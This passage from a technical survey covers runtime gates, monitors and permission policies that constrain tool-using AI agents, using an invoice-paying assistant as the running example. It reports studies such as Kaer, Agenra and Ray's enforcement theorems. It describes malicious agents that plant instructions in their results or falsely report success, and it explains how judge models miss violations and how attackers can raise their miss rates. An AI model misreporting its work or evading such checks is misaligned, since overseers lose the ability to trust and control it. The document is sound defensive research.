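- Each subtask uses only tools that the user has allowed for the task, or has approved separately for that subtask.
- Each agent's output goes only to agents that may receive it.
- A later subtask uses the output of every subtask except the last.

If a repair needs a tool that the user hasn't allowed, the orchestrator asks the user, and the repair is rejected if the user refuses. Each task also has a failure limit, so a malicious agent can't keep the team replanning forever.

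To test Kaer, Mallick and colleagues wrote 14 tasks with obstacles that appear only during the work, such as a build in which each corrected error reveals another. They combined these with 14 goals for an attacker who controls the agent that reads files. This gave 70 runs without an attack and 820 with one for each system and model. They compared Kaer with Magentic-One, a team of agents without a defence, and with ControlValve, which fixes the permitted sequences of agents before the task begins. A further version of Kaer let failing agents explain themselves in free text. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed without an attack, followed by the share of attacks that failed:

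| System | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 91.4% / 35.0% | 78.6% / 47.8% | 84.3% / 50.1% |
| ControlValve | 54.3% / 69.8% | 34.3% / 80.4% | 54.3% / 78.7% |
| Kaer with free text | 74.3% / 75.7% | 60.0% / 76.3% | 51.4% / 72.3% |
| Kaer | 64.3% / 92.3% | 65.7% / 88.0% | 41.4% / 79.9% |

The last two rows are the most informative to compare because they differ only in their failure reports. With GPT-5.6 Sol, replacing free-text failure reports with fixed reasons cut successful attacks from 199 to 63. It also cut the share of completed tasks by ten percentage points, though it raised that share with GPT-5.6 Terra.

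The fixed reasons prevent honest agents from passing on some information that other agents need. With both GPT models, Kaer reliably solved the same 8 of the 14 tasks. Most of the others depended on something an agent learned along the way, such as which web page contained a revenue figure. An agent can report that it didn't find the figure, but not that another agent should look on the investor page. This limitation seems unavoidable in the design, since an attacker could also use a field for the page's address to supply an address.

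The four conditions don't rule out the attacks that still succeeded. In some, the malicious agent reported success and put an instruction in its result, which the next agent followed using tools it was allowed to use. In others, the malicious agent reported success without having done the work. This second kind of attack worked in 34% of attempts with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with none against Magentic-One, whose orchestrator reads every reply. Mallick and colleagues then had a language model check each result, allowing it to object only for the same 13 reasons. When the malicious agent always reported success, the share of attacks that failed rose from about 87% to 96.8% with both GPT models. The language model can misjudge a result, so this check adds no guarantee.

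An attacker who knows the 13 reasons could also choose them strategically. For example, an agent that repeatedly reports a missing input might get the planner to send it other agents' results. But it would receive only results that the rules permit it to see, and each attempt would count towards the limit on failures. Mallick and colleagues describe this attack but don't report a separate test of it.

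Kaer also doesn't inspect the arguments of permitted calls. A repaired plan could meet all four conditions and still pay a stranger if the subtask had permission to use the payment tool, so the invoice assistant would need its gate as well.

### When a wider permission breaks a workflow

Oddly, giving an agent more permission can stop it from doing work it could do before. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, demonstrate this for permissions that an agent uses up. Their example involves deleting two objects, but payments work the same way. Suppose the invoice assistant has two permissions, and for each payment the gate uses the first one that fits:

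1. One payment to the cleaning company.
2. One payment to the electricity supplier.

The assistant can pay both bills in either order. Suppose somebody widens permission 1 to cover either company. If the assistant then pays the electricity bill first, the gate uses up permission 1, and no permission remains for paying the cleaning company. The change also allows two payments to the electricity supplier, one under each permission.

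A more sophisticated gate can't always avoid this. Suppose one permission covers electricity or cleaning and the other covers electricity or water. If the electricity bill arrives first, the gate has to use up one of them before the next bill arrives, which could be for cleaning or water. If it uses up the permission that the next bill needs, it has to block a payment that it could have allowed.

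In Agenra, Shivakumar and colleagues therefore check whether a policy change breaks an existing workflow, whereas Progent checks whether it allows any new call. Let W(P) be the set of call sequences that can run to the end under policy P. A change from P to P′ preserves existing work if W(P) ⊆ W(P′), which means that every sequence that worked before still works.

Agenra tries to prove that the change is harmless to existing work. Some changes qualify because of their form, such as raising a limit or adding a permission at the end of the list. For others, Agenra proposes a way to match each use of an old permission to a use of a new one, and the proof checker Lean verifies that the match never fails. The researchers wrote 51 policy changes to test it. Agenra certified all 21 that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that broke something. They note that these changes aren't a representative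 sample of real ones and that a change without a certificate isn't necessarily harmful. The proofs also assume that calls run one at a time and that the Python code around the Lean program is correct.

Agenra also certified one real change, in which the developers of Dyad, an open-source app builder, raised an agent's quota of free messages from five to ten. However, the real program differs from the model. Dyad gives back the quota if a message fails, while Agenra treats a failed call as a used permission because the call may have had an effect before it failed.

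A change can be unsafe even if every existing workflow still works. One test application is allowed to send a report only once. Raising the limit to two breaks no workflow, and Agenra certifies the change, but the application can then send the report twice. A company that widens a policy therefore needs someone to approve the newly permitted actions, as well as a check like Agenra's for workflows that might stop working.

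### Sub-agents

A planner can also change its plan by starting a sub-agent. If the sub-agent could receive permissions that its parent lacks, the parent could escape its scope by delegating. The same subset test, A(child) ⊆ A(parent), prevents this. If it holds at every handover, no agent down the chain can act outside the original scope.

A sub-agent should usually get far fewer permissions than its parent. For example, a sub-agent that helps the invoice assistant find a missing attachment needs to read mail but doesn't need the payment tool. If a malicious e-mail takes over this sub-agent, it can affect payments only through what the sub-agent reports back.

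If the gate checks the subset only when a sub-agent starts, a sub-agent that started at eleven keeps its old permissions even after the finance manager removes a supplier at noon. The gate can prevent this by checking each call against both the sub-agent's own policy and the parent's current one, and allowing only calls that both permit. Agenra similarly requires every action to fit both a user policy and an application policy, each with its own counters.

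Kaer avoids part of the problem by not letting agents start other agents. The orchestrator assigns each subtask only tools that the user has allowed. If the user approves an extra tool for a subtask, the approval applies only to that subtask and the agent assigned to it. It lapses if the planner gives the subtask to another agent.

Shi and colleagues describe using Progent with either one policy for a whole team of agents or a separate policy for each agent. They tested a single policy on a coordinator with six specialists, and it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. A single policy keeps the team within its joint scope, but it doesn't prevent the agent that reads mail from making payments. Separate policies can, if something enforces the subset rule between them.

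### Three changes to the invoice assistant's plan

When the bank's old interface stops working, the planner may try the new one with the same account, amount and invoice number. This needs no approval if the finance manager has authorised payments to listed suppliers and the gate already recognises both interfaces as ways of making one. If the policy names only the old interface, a call to the new one is outside A(P), and would count as an expansion under Progent's test even though the money would go to the same place. Permissions that refer to effects avoid this, as in Agenra, where each tool comes with a declaration of what it does. But somebody trustworthy has to write the declaration for the new interface, because a planner that could write it might describe a payment as a harmless lookup.

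If it is unclear whether the first attempt went through, the gate should block the retry until the bank confirms that it didn't.

The electricity supplier, which is already listed in the policy, e-mails that it has changed banks. Replacing its account number in the policy removes one permitted account and adds another, so the new set isn't a subset of the old one, and the change needs approval. The finance manager should confirm it by calling a number she already has, since a fraudster could have written the e-mail and included his own phone number.

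This expansion is easy to miss. Suppose the policy lets the assistant pay suppliers by name, and the payment tool looks up the account. The call to pay the electricity supplier 1,200 euros is the same before and after the change, and a solver that compares the two policies finds no difference. The expansion happens in the supplier list, so any edit to the list must require approval too. Agenra also guards against changes in the middle of a task. If the designated lookup returns one address and later a different one, Agenra permanently invalidates that entry for the task. Under the same rule, a conflicting account number would stop the assistant's payment instead of redirecting it.

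A pipe bursts, and a plumber who isn't on the list of suppliers sends a bill for 640 euros. No permitted plan leads to this payment, so the assistant can't make it by replanning. It has to ask the finance manager, and the request should show her the account, the amount and the source of the bill. Such requests should be rare, because people who see many of them tend to stop reading them.

She can approve a single payment of 640 euros to that account for that invoice, valid until the end of the day. The daily limit still applies. If the assistant has already paid 4,500 euros that day, the gate blocks the plumber's bill unless she also raises the limit, which is a separate expansion. After the payment, the policy can return to its earlier version without approval, because removing the permission narrows the policy. If she added the plumber to the supplier list instead, the assistant could pay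 up to 2,000 euros on any later invoice in his name without asking her again.

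## Which rules can be enforced with certainty?

Suppose the finance manager adds three rules to the gate's supplier list and two limits. The assistant must not e-mail anyone after it has opened the payroll. The supplier must eventually confirm every payment. Nothing the assistant sends to a supplier may reveal anything about the company's bank balance. The gate can guarantee the payroll rule, but it can't guarantee the other two, however well somebody programs it.

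In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program just before a violation.

### What a monitor can know

Schneider's monitor sees the steps a program has taken and the one it is about to take. It can't see what the program will do later, or what it would have done with different inputs. Any rule that such a monitor enforces must therefore meet three conditions:

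- The monitor can judge each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair it. The program might stop at any moment and leave the violation standing.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps. Otherwise there would be no moment at which to stop the program.

A rule that meets all three is a safety property. "No payment above 2,000 euros" is one, because a payment of 2,100 euros breaks it at a definite step and no later step can undo the violation. Rules about who may use which file or tool are safety properties too.

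Schneider represents such rules as security automata. A security automaton has states connected by arrows, and each arrow is labeled with the program steps it matches. If no arrow matches the program's next step, the monitor stops the program.

One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in the state "no file read", where the program may do anything, including send messages. Only reading a file moves the automaton to its other state, "file read", where the program may do anything except send. No action leads back to the first state, so the program can never send again. If a program sends a message, reads a file, does a calculation and tries to send another message, the monitor stops it at the fourth step.

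The payroll rule uses the same automaton, with "payroll opened" in place of "file read". Schneider warns that such an automaton captures the intended rule only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending, including obscure ones. The invoice assistant can send information to outsiders through e-mail, a calendar invitation, or the reference line of a bank transfer. If "send" means only e-mail, the gate can follow the automaton perfectly and still let the assistant disclose a salary in a payment reference.

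The daily limit also fits this scheme, with the total paid so far as the state. In cents, there are 500,001 possible totals from 0 to 5,000 euros, so nobody would draw the diagram. Schneider writes large automata with variables and conditions instead, which for the invoice assistant could look like this:

```
start:                       T = 0
payment of x euros to a
  listed account, if
  0 < x ≤ 2,000 and
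  T + x ≤ 5,000:             T becomes T + x
new day:                     T becomes 0
any other step that is
  not a payment:             T stays the same
```

A payment that would take T above 5,000 fits none of these lines, so the gate refuses it.

Schneider's monitor would shut the assistant down at this point, whereas the gate refuses the payment and lets the assistant continue. He found that giving monitors this milder option doesn't let them enforce any additional rules. He also found that monitors are easy to combine. If one enforces the daily limit and another enforces the payroll rule, requiring every step to pass both monitors enforces both rules.

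### Rules about the future

The rule that the supplier must eventually confirm every payment is a liveness property, which requires that something good happens at some point. If Monday's payment is still unconfirmed on Tuesday, the confirmation could arrive on Wednesday or any later day. The rule never definitely fails at any step, so the gate has no step to block.

Schneider gives the example of a seller whose customer has paid for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller's software from doing anything except delivering the service. But it can't guarantee delivery, because the software may stop.

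The finance manager can get part of what she wants by replacing her rule with a safety property that forbids the assistant to pay a supplier whose previous payment is still unconfirmed. Each supplier then has at most one unconfirmed payment, of at most 2,000 euros. But an honest supplier who never sends confirmations gets paid only once.

Adding a deadline to a rule doesn't always make it enforceable. "The supplier must confirm every payment within 30 days" is a safety property, because a violation can be detected on day 31. However, Schneider points out that some safety properties are unenforceable because a monitor can't stop time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes this precise by distinguishing steps that a monitor can prevent from steps that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation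 comes from a step it can prevent.

Basin and colleagues compare two timed rules. The first forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The monitor can enforce this rule because only a login can break it. The second requires a delivery within three time units of every request. This rule is broken by a clock tick, so the monitor can only record the violation.

The invoice assistant's gate could therefore enforce a waiting period, such as no payments to an account for three days after its number changes, but not a requirement to pay every bill within 30 days.

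The same distinction applies to people. If the finance manager also makes payments herself through the bank's website, the gate may detect them but can't prevent them. If the gate receives a record of her payments in time, it can guarantee that the assistant makes no payment that would take the company's total for the day above 5,000 euros, but it can't guarantee that the company stays within that limit.

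### Rules that compare runs

A monitor that sees only a single run can't tell whether the assistant has followed the rule about the bank balance. Suppose the assistant tells the electricity supplier that its money will arrive on Friday. If the assistant would have written the same e-mail whatever the balance, the supplier learns nothing about the balance. If it would have promised Wednesday when the balance was higher, the supplier can infer that the balance is low. The actual run looks the same in both cases.

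Schneider therefore concludes that no monitor of this kind can enforce exact limits on information flow, or what an observer can infer. His analysis also implies that blocking additional runs can never violate a safety property but can create an information leak. For example, if a gate blocks a routine Monday e-mail whenever the balance is low, a supplier who doesn't get it learns something about the balance.

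Monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter safety property instead. The finance manager could forbid the assistant to e-mail any supplier after it has looked up the balance. That would stop it from passing on the figure, but also from sending a harmless question about a missing attachment. The labels of Costa and colleagues can also block an e-mail that doesn't use the confidential part of the prompt.

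### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more rules if it doesn't have to decide immediately. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker study edit automata, which can suppress a program's steps and insert new ones. An edit automaton can hold back a series of steps while making it appear to the program that they have succeeded. It releases them once the series as a whole complies with the rule.

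Suppose the finance manager, rather than the supplier, has to confirm every payment. When the assistant requests a payment, the edit automaton queues it and reports success. The payment goes out only when the manager confirms it, so the rule holds even if she never does.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce any renewal property, as long as software can check whether a finite run complies and a run with no steps complies. A rule is a renewal property if an endless run complies exactly when it keeps reaching points at which the run so far complies. Renewal properties include all safety properties and some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually carry out an audit".

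Not every liveness property qualifies. Ligatti and colleagues consider a rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. A program could obey this rule but always open a new resource before closing the previous one, so its resources would never all be closed at once. An edit automaton that waited until they were all closed would hold everything back forever. The payment queue has the same problem if each confirmation covers one payment and new requests keep arriving before the finance manager has confirmed the old ones. The problem doesn't arise if each confirmation covers the whole queue.

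An edit automaton can hold back only steps whose results it can imitate. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an e-mail, wait for the reply, see what the program does with it and then undo the sending. The recipient can't reply until the e-mail is actually sent. Likewise, a supplier can't confirm receiving a payment that the gate is still holding, and once the gate releases the payment, it can't take it back.

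Delay is therefore useful for actions whose results nobody outside needs yet. The assistant can edit files in a separate folder, leave e-mails as drafts and hold payments in a batch until four o'clock. The gate should report a held payment to the planner as pending, not completed. Otherwise, the planner may notify a supplier that the money is on its way.

### A theorem for tool-using agents

Agents' actions carry data such as amounts and addresses, many are irreversible, and some rules depend on questions that software can't answer reliably. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, adapts the older theory to these conditions. His gate receives the actions that have already taken effect, the proposed action, and the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, which he calls predicates. It can allow the action, block it or substitute another. Ideally, it has two qualities:

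- Soundness: whatever the agent proposes, the actions that take effect never break the rule.
- Transparency: if the agent's proposals comply throughout, the gate doesn't change any of them.

Ray's characterisation theorem concerns deterministic gates with a particular kind of memory, which can include stored values and a separate counter for each recipient. Such a gate can be both sound and transparent for a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and an automaton with this kind of memory can recognise every run that hasn't yet broken it. (The theorem excludes rules that no run at all could satisfy.)

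To prove the "if" part, Ray runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks any action that would put the automaton in a bad state. The "only if" part explains why better programming can't help. If a rule isn't a safety property, some endless run breaks it even though every finite beginning of that run could be continued in a way that follows the rule. At each step, the run up to and including the proposed action could still comply, so transparency requires the gate to allow it. The gate therefore allows every action in the run, and the agent breaks the rule.

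Ray illustrates this with the rule that a confirmation must follow every payment. The agent may be about to confirm, so the gate has to allow the payment. If the confirmation never comes, the money is already gone. Making random decisions or substituting actions doesn't solve the problem.

A gate could still keep this rule by blocking all payments, but the theorem shows that it can't do so without obstructing compliant work. An edit automaton could enforce the rule by holding payments back, so Ray's gates are strictly weaker than edit automata. He attributes the difference to irreversible actions.

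The theorem assumes that the answers to the yes-or-no questions are correct. Ray's main example is an assistant that must not transfer more than a fixed amount to any recipient in a day, send anything after the user has revoked its access, or e-mail personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list. Software can check the first two rules from names, amounts and dates, but deciding whether a text contains personal information takes judgement. If the judge wrongly answers "no", the gate applies the rule correctly to that answer and lets the e-mail through. Ray covers such errors in separate statistical theorems.

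For the invoice assistant, software can determine whether an account is on the list, but not whether an invoice is genuine. Even simple facts need a trustworthy source. Ray's daily cap relies on a trusted clock to date each transfer, because an agent that could choose the date could start a new day whenever it reached the limit.

### Which policies can software analyse?

Before using a policy, the finance manager might want to know whether it can ever block anything. If a typo makes a rule apply only to amounts both above 2,000 and below 1,500 euros, the rule will never take effect, and the company will think it has a protection that doesn't exist.

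This mistake is easy to find, but Ray proves that no program can find every mistake of this kind once the policy language has two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program. Somebody could therefore write a policy that blocks an action exactly when a given program eventually halts, and no general method can determine whether a program halts.

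The gate can still enforce such a policy, because it only has to update the counters after each action and read their current values. But the company no longer has a check that is guaranteed to determine in advance whether the policy does anything.

Ray also describes a restricted language in which this check always gives an answer. Its counters only go up, each test compares a counter with a fixed number, and each recipient's counters are independent of everyone else's. The check needs an amount of memory that grows moderately with the length of the policy (in technical terms, the problem is in PSPACE), though it may take a very long time. Two simplifications make it possible:

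- With a cap of 5,000 euros, every total above 5,000 has the same consequences, so the checker can treat them all as one value.
- If some run takes one supplier over its cap, a run that involves only that supplier does so too. The checker can therefore follow one supplier instead of all of them.

Ray used a program to compare these simplifications with the full counters in small cases. He describes this as a regression check, so the result still depends on a pen-and-paper proof that no proof checker has verified.

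The restricted language can express caps per recipient, limits on how often an agent may act, and a ban on sending after access has been revoked. It can also express the assistant's daily limit if each date has its own counter that starts at zero, so that no counter has to be reset. Some reasonable additions don't fit. Letting credit notes reduce the total would make a counter go down. Checking that the company never pays a supplier more than it has ordered would compare two counters, and Ray warns that such comparisons can make counters that only go up as powerful as counters that also go down. The company's gate can still enforce these rules, but the company may have to look for mistakes by testing examples.

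Basin and colleagues study whether software can determine if a monitor could enforce a given rule. It can if a finite automaton can describe the rule, although making that determination is also a PSPACE problem. No general method exists for rules written as context-free grammars, which can describe structures nested to any depth.

### A guarantee for every reply

These enforcement results hold regardless of how the planner chooses its actions. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* uses this independence in a proof about a complete agent system. Sub-agents, which may use language models, send proposed changes to a central program, and only this program can change the shared state.

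The proof represents all the model replies and tool responses in a run as one ordered sequence, ω. Once ω is fixed, the run is deterministic. If the starting state satisfies the system's rules, the theorem guarantees that every state the system can reach does too, for every possible ω.

The main argument is by induction. The central program works out the state that a proposal would produce and adopts it only if that state satisfies every rule, so each step leads from one valid state to another. Because the program checks the resulting state, it also catches some errors in the company's own code. If a bug recorded a payment of 1,000 euros as 10,000, the total would exceed the limit and the program would reject the change. But if the bug recorded the payment as 100 euros, the recorded state would still satisfy the rules even after the real payments had exceeded the limit.

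Under the paper's confinement result, each agent can also see and affect only its own slice of the state. The designer lists what each process needs to read or write, and an agent's slice combines the lists for all the processes assigned to it. An agent that matches credit notes with invoices would get those documents and nothing from the payroll. The model can't pass on a salary that the software never gave it. Confinement can therefore protect information in a way that Schneider's monitor can't, because it withholds the data before the model runs instead of detecting a leak in what the model does.

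A refusal could still reveal information that isn't in an agent's slice. Suppose the central program tells an agent that its proposal to pay 100 euros would exceed the daily limit. The agent then knows that the company has already paid more than 4,900 euros.

In versions that let a human supervisor decide difficult cases, these guarantees hold only if every change the supervisor makes follows the rules. A language model also wrote about 90% of the appendix that contains the proofs, and the paper's author caught errors in earlier versions of it. The induction is simple enough to check by hand, but the formalism around it deserves an independent review.

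### When stopping is dangerous

Enforcing a rule by blocking actions relies on the assumption that doing nothing is safe. In Ray's characterisation theorem, blocking has no external effect, and the model leaves out delays and the agent's later attempts. The assumption is reasonable for most single payments, but less so for a task with several steps. Suppose the assistant is changing the company's insurance. The gate allows it to cancel the old contract, then blocks the first premium payment on the new one because of the daily limit. Both verdicts follow the rules, but together they leave the company uninsured overnight.

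Moving machines have less time, so the control layer needs a safe action to substitute for the planner's, as with the self-driving car in AgentSpec's tests. Engineers have to verify this fallback in advance, and the layer has to switch early enough for the fallback to work.

Lui Sha described a general design for this, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. It pairs a complex controller that performs well, but that nobody can prove safe, with a simpler one that may perform worse. Engineers have proved that the simpler controller can keep the machine within its limits from a known set of states, called the recovery region. The complex controller runs as long as the machine will stay in this region, and a switch hands control to the simpler one before the machine can leave it. The machine then stays within its limits even if the complex controller has errors, as long as the switch, the simpler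 controller and the engineers' description of the machine are correct.

Suppose a planner drives a delivery vehicle towards a wall at 10 metres per second. The fallback is full braking, which slows the vehicle by 5 metres per second every second. At speed v, the vehicle needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop, which is 10 metres at its current speed. The gate makes a decision every half second.

Letting the planner drive until the wall is 10 metres away can cause a crash. Suppose the wall is 12 metres away and the planner proposes to accelerate by 2 metres per second every second. By the next decision, the vehicle has travelled 5.25 metres and reached 11 metres per second. It now needs 12.1 metres to stop but has only 6.75, so even with full braking it hits the wall at about 7.3 metres per second.

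The gate therefore has to check whether full braking will still work after the proposed action:

| Action for the next half second | Distance travelled | Braking distance afterwards | Minimum distance to the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate (2 m/s²) | 5.25 m | 12.1 m | 17.35 m |
| Keep the same speed | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m |
| Brake gently (2 m/s²) | 4.75 m | 8.1 m | 12.85 m |
| Brake fully (5 m/s²) | 4.375 m | 5.625 m | 10 m |

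At 16 metres from the wall, the gate lets the planner maintain the vehicle's speed but replaces a proposal to accelerate with full braking. At 14 metres, it lets the planner brake gently but not maintain speed. Every action the gate allows leaves enough distance to stop by braking fully at the next decision. If the vehicle starts with enough distance, this fallback is therefore always available and the vehicle never hits the wall. Like the proof for the daily limit, this proof is by induction and holds whatever the planner proposes.

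Unlike the daily limit, this rule also depends on physics. If ice halves the braking power, the vehicle needs 20 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. A gate still set for a dry road will approve actions that end in a crash.

Delay also matters more than it does for payments. At this speed, every tenth of a second before the brakes engage adds a metre to the vehicle's stopping distance. Waiting two seconds for a language model's response would add 20 metres, and asking a person would probably add more.

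Frequent switching between controllers can also cause problems. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) analyse agents that adjust or replace controllers while a machine is running. They note that standard stability proofs for switching require the switches to be far enough apart on average, and that switching and delay jointly affect stability. If the gate returns control as soon as the vehicle slows down, the planner may accelerate again at once, and the vehicle could lurch as control passes back and forth. Designers can reduce this by requiring a larger safety margin for returning control than for taking it away.

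In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields for systems that learn by trial and error. Software works out the safe actions from a safety property and a simplified model of the environment with a finite number of states. It treats the problem as a game against an environment that always makes the worst possible move, and finds the states from which the system can avoid a violation forever. The shield then permits only actions that keep the system in those states, either by giving the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or by replacing an unsafe action after the learner has chosen it.

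Ray places his own gate in this tradition. He notes that shields assume a finite model and a condition that software can check exactly. Probabilistic shields extend the idea to partly random environments. Engineers can write a finite model for the delivery vehicle with a few speeds and distances, but nobody has one for everything that suppliers, banks and insurers might do.

The insurance problem doesn't need a complete model, because the finance manager can identify the dangerous gap in cover. She can forbid the assistant from cancelling the old contract until the new insurer has confirmed that cover has begun. This rule is a safety property because cancelling without that confirmation breaks it at a definite step. If the gate blocks the first premium, the old contract is still in force, and the assistant can try again the next day.

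## What can be promised when a rule depends on judgement or chance?

The gate can check an account number against a list, but it can't use a list to decide whether an e-mail breaks the rule "send no personal data to anyone outside the company". A name next to a salary is obviously personal data. "The colleague who handles the water bills will be back from surgery on Tuesday" arguably is too, although it contains neither a name nor a number. To apply this rule, the gate needs a classifier, a language model or a person to judge the e-mail, and any of these will sometimes be wrong.

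Other rules are uncertain because their outcomes depend partly on chance. A delivery vehicle on an icy road has some chance of crashing whatever it does, so no gate can rule out a crash. In both cases, the company can at best get a limit on how often something goes wrong, and that limit holds only under assumptions the gate can't check.

### Misses and false blocks

A judge typically gives each proposed action a score, say from 0 to 100, for how likely it is to break the rule. The gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. A miss is a violating action that gets through, and a false block is a compliant action that the gate stops.

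Suppose the invoice assistant writes 1,000 e-mails, of which 20 contain personal data. A fairly good judge might produce these results:

| Threshold | Violating e-mails missed (of 20) | Harmless e-mails blocked (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6 | 10 |
| 50 | 2 | 49 |
| 20 | 0 | 392 |

Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks. At a threshold of 50, the judge wrongly flags only 5% of the harmless e-mails, but 49 of the 67 e-mails that the gate blocks are harmless, because harmless e-mails are much more common than harmful ones.

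Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result from statistics, to show that tuning has a limit. For any permitted miss rate, the information available about each action sets a minimum rate of false blocks, and no threshold, vote or extra layer of software can go below it with the same information.

New information helps only if the judge can use it. Ray built 123 pairs of tool calls in which the call and the instruction behind it were identical, but the instruction came from the user in one version and, without authorisation, from a tool's output in the other. A judge that sees only the call can do no better than chance. When Ray also supplied the source, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher score in about 97% of pairs, one with 3 billion in 56%, and one with half a billion in 50% (counting ties as half). Software that records provenance can make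 this particular distinction without a judge.

Adding a second judge may help less than expected. If each judge misses 10% of violations and the gate blocks whatever either of them flags, the pair misses 1% when their errors are independent. If both tend to miss the same violations, as two similar language models probably would, the pair could still miss as many as 10%. False blocks can only stay the same or rise. If each judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless e-mails, together they flag between 5% and 10%.

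### Repeatable verdicts can be wrong

The company can make the gate give the same e-mail the same verdict every time by fixing the judge's model version, prompt and threshold, and by using deterministic inference. For example, if the sentence about surgery scores 30 and the threshold is 50, it will always get through.

Freezing the judge is still worthwhile, because test results then don't go out of date when a supplier updates the model. But the gate guarantees only that it blocks every e-mail scoring 50 or more, and an e-mail with personal data may score lower.

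Judges generally get weaker when an attacker can alter what they read. In Ray's tests, most judges missed more violations after a small change to their input that left the violations the same.

### How a small miss rate adds up

Suppose the judge misses 1% of violations and the planner makes 50 violating attempts. If the errors are independent, the chance that the judge catches all 50 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%, so the chance of at least one miss is about 39.5%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a judge that misses only about one violation in 1,000.

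A violation is less likely to get through if the planner seldom breaks the rule. If each of its 50 proposals has a 10% chance of being a violation, the chance that at least one violation gets through is about 4.9%.

The errors may well not be independent. A frozen judge gives 50 copies of the same e-mail the same verdict, so the chance of a miss stays at 1%. Fifty different wordings are closer to independent attempts. However the errors are related, the chance of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, 50 × 1% = 50%. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can raise the chance of a miss per attempt above 1%.

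### Choosing a threshold from known violations

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from a sample of known violations. It needs no assumption about how good the judge is or how its scores are distributed. For a rule that applies to one e-mail at a time, it works like this:

1. Decide what share of violations the gate may miss, for example 5%.
2. Collect violations, for example 99 e-mails that people have confirmed contain personal data.
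3. Have the judge score them, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Multiply the permitted share by the number of examples plus one, and round down. Here, 0.05 × 100 = 5.
5. Use the fifth-lowest score as the threshold. If step 4 gives zero, block everything.

When the assistant writes another e-mail with personal data, the e-mail's score can take any of 100 places in a ranking with the 99 example scores. If the new e-mail is the same sort of violation as the examples, each place is equally likely. The gate misses the e-mail only if its score is in one of the five lowest places, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%.

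This works even with a poor judge, but calibration limits only missed violations. A poor judge gives many violations low scores, which leads to a low threshold and many false blocks.

Ray divides the permitted chance by 50 to cover an episode with up to 50 proposals, so a limit of 5% for the episode becomes 0.1% for each proposal. Because the separate chances add up to at most 5%, the limit holds even if the judge's errors within an episode are related. However, the company needs a much larger sample, with at least 999 known violations, to get any threshold that doesn't block everything.

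Calibrating on whole episodes avoids the division. The company takes the lowest score of any violation in each recorded episode and sets the threshold from those scores. As few as 19 episodes can then support a 5% limit, but they have to resemble future episodes as a whole.

The requirement that examples and future cases be "the same sort" is more precisely called exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the known and future violations together is equally likely. This fails if the assistant starts writing to suppliers in another language, or if the company switches to a planner that makes different mistakes. It also fails if an attacker chooses the violations. Ray shows that an attacker who can raise the miss rate by up to one percentage point at each of 50 steps can raise the limit for the episode by up to 50 percentage points, for example from 5% to 55%.

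Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over the samples the company might have collected, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that misses more than 5% of violations. The guarantee also averages over kinds of violation. If one violation in 20 concerns somebody's health, the gate could miss all of these and still meet the target.

### Twenty-three judges with too few examples

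Ray tested calibration with 23 judges, including open models, commercial models and a dedicated safety classifier. Each scored 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 97 of them ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals. For a random pair of one ordinary task and one attacker's goal, the weakest judge scored the attacker's goal higher 66% of the time and the strongest 86%. Larger models were not consistently better.

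He then repeatedly split the instructions in half, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. With a target of 5%, calibration set all 23 judges to block everything, mainly because the sample was too small. A 5% target needs at least 19 violations for calibration, and half of the 35 available is 17 or 18, so even a perfect judge would have been set to block everything.

Looser targets reveal the judges' own limits. At a 10% target, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. At 20%, it missed 13.8%, with an upper confidence limit of 26.4%, which is too high to confirm that it met the target. Across four targets and 23 judges, only 26 of the 92 results had both a threshold that let anything through and an upper confidence limit within the target.

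These judges received only the instructions, without the surrounding conversation, which makes the task unusually hard. On a separate set of 60 labelled actions, a judge with 7 billion parameters missed 6.4% of violations at the 10% target and blocked only 3% of compliant actions. Llama-Guard-3, a classifier built to detect harmful content, caught 85% of the violations in that set but only 54% of the attackers' goals in AgentDojo. A company therefore has to test a judge on violations of its own rules, and it may have few of them.

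### Putting the judge in front of a running agent

Ray also placed judges between a small open model and AgentDojo's tools, and ran 949 episodes with attacks in each condition:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 70 of 100 | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 50 of 100 | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

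The stricter gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4. The milder one reduced them to 30, a drop that could be due to chance. The two gates differ in both judge and threshold, so the table doesn't show that smaller judges are safer.

Much of the stricter gate's blocking prevented no attacks. In the office workspace, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the stricter gate still cut the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. However, the number of blocked calls only roughly indicates how much work is lost. In the banking tasks, the gate blocked 91% of calls, yet the share of completed tasks fell only from 38.2% to 37.5%. Repeated attempts at the same blocked call may explain some of this, because each attempt counts separately.

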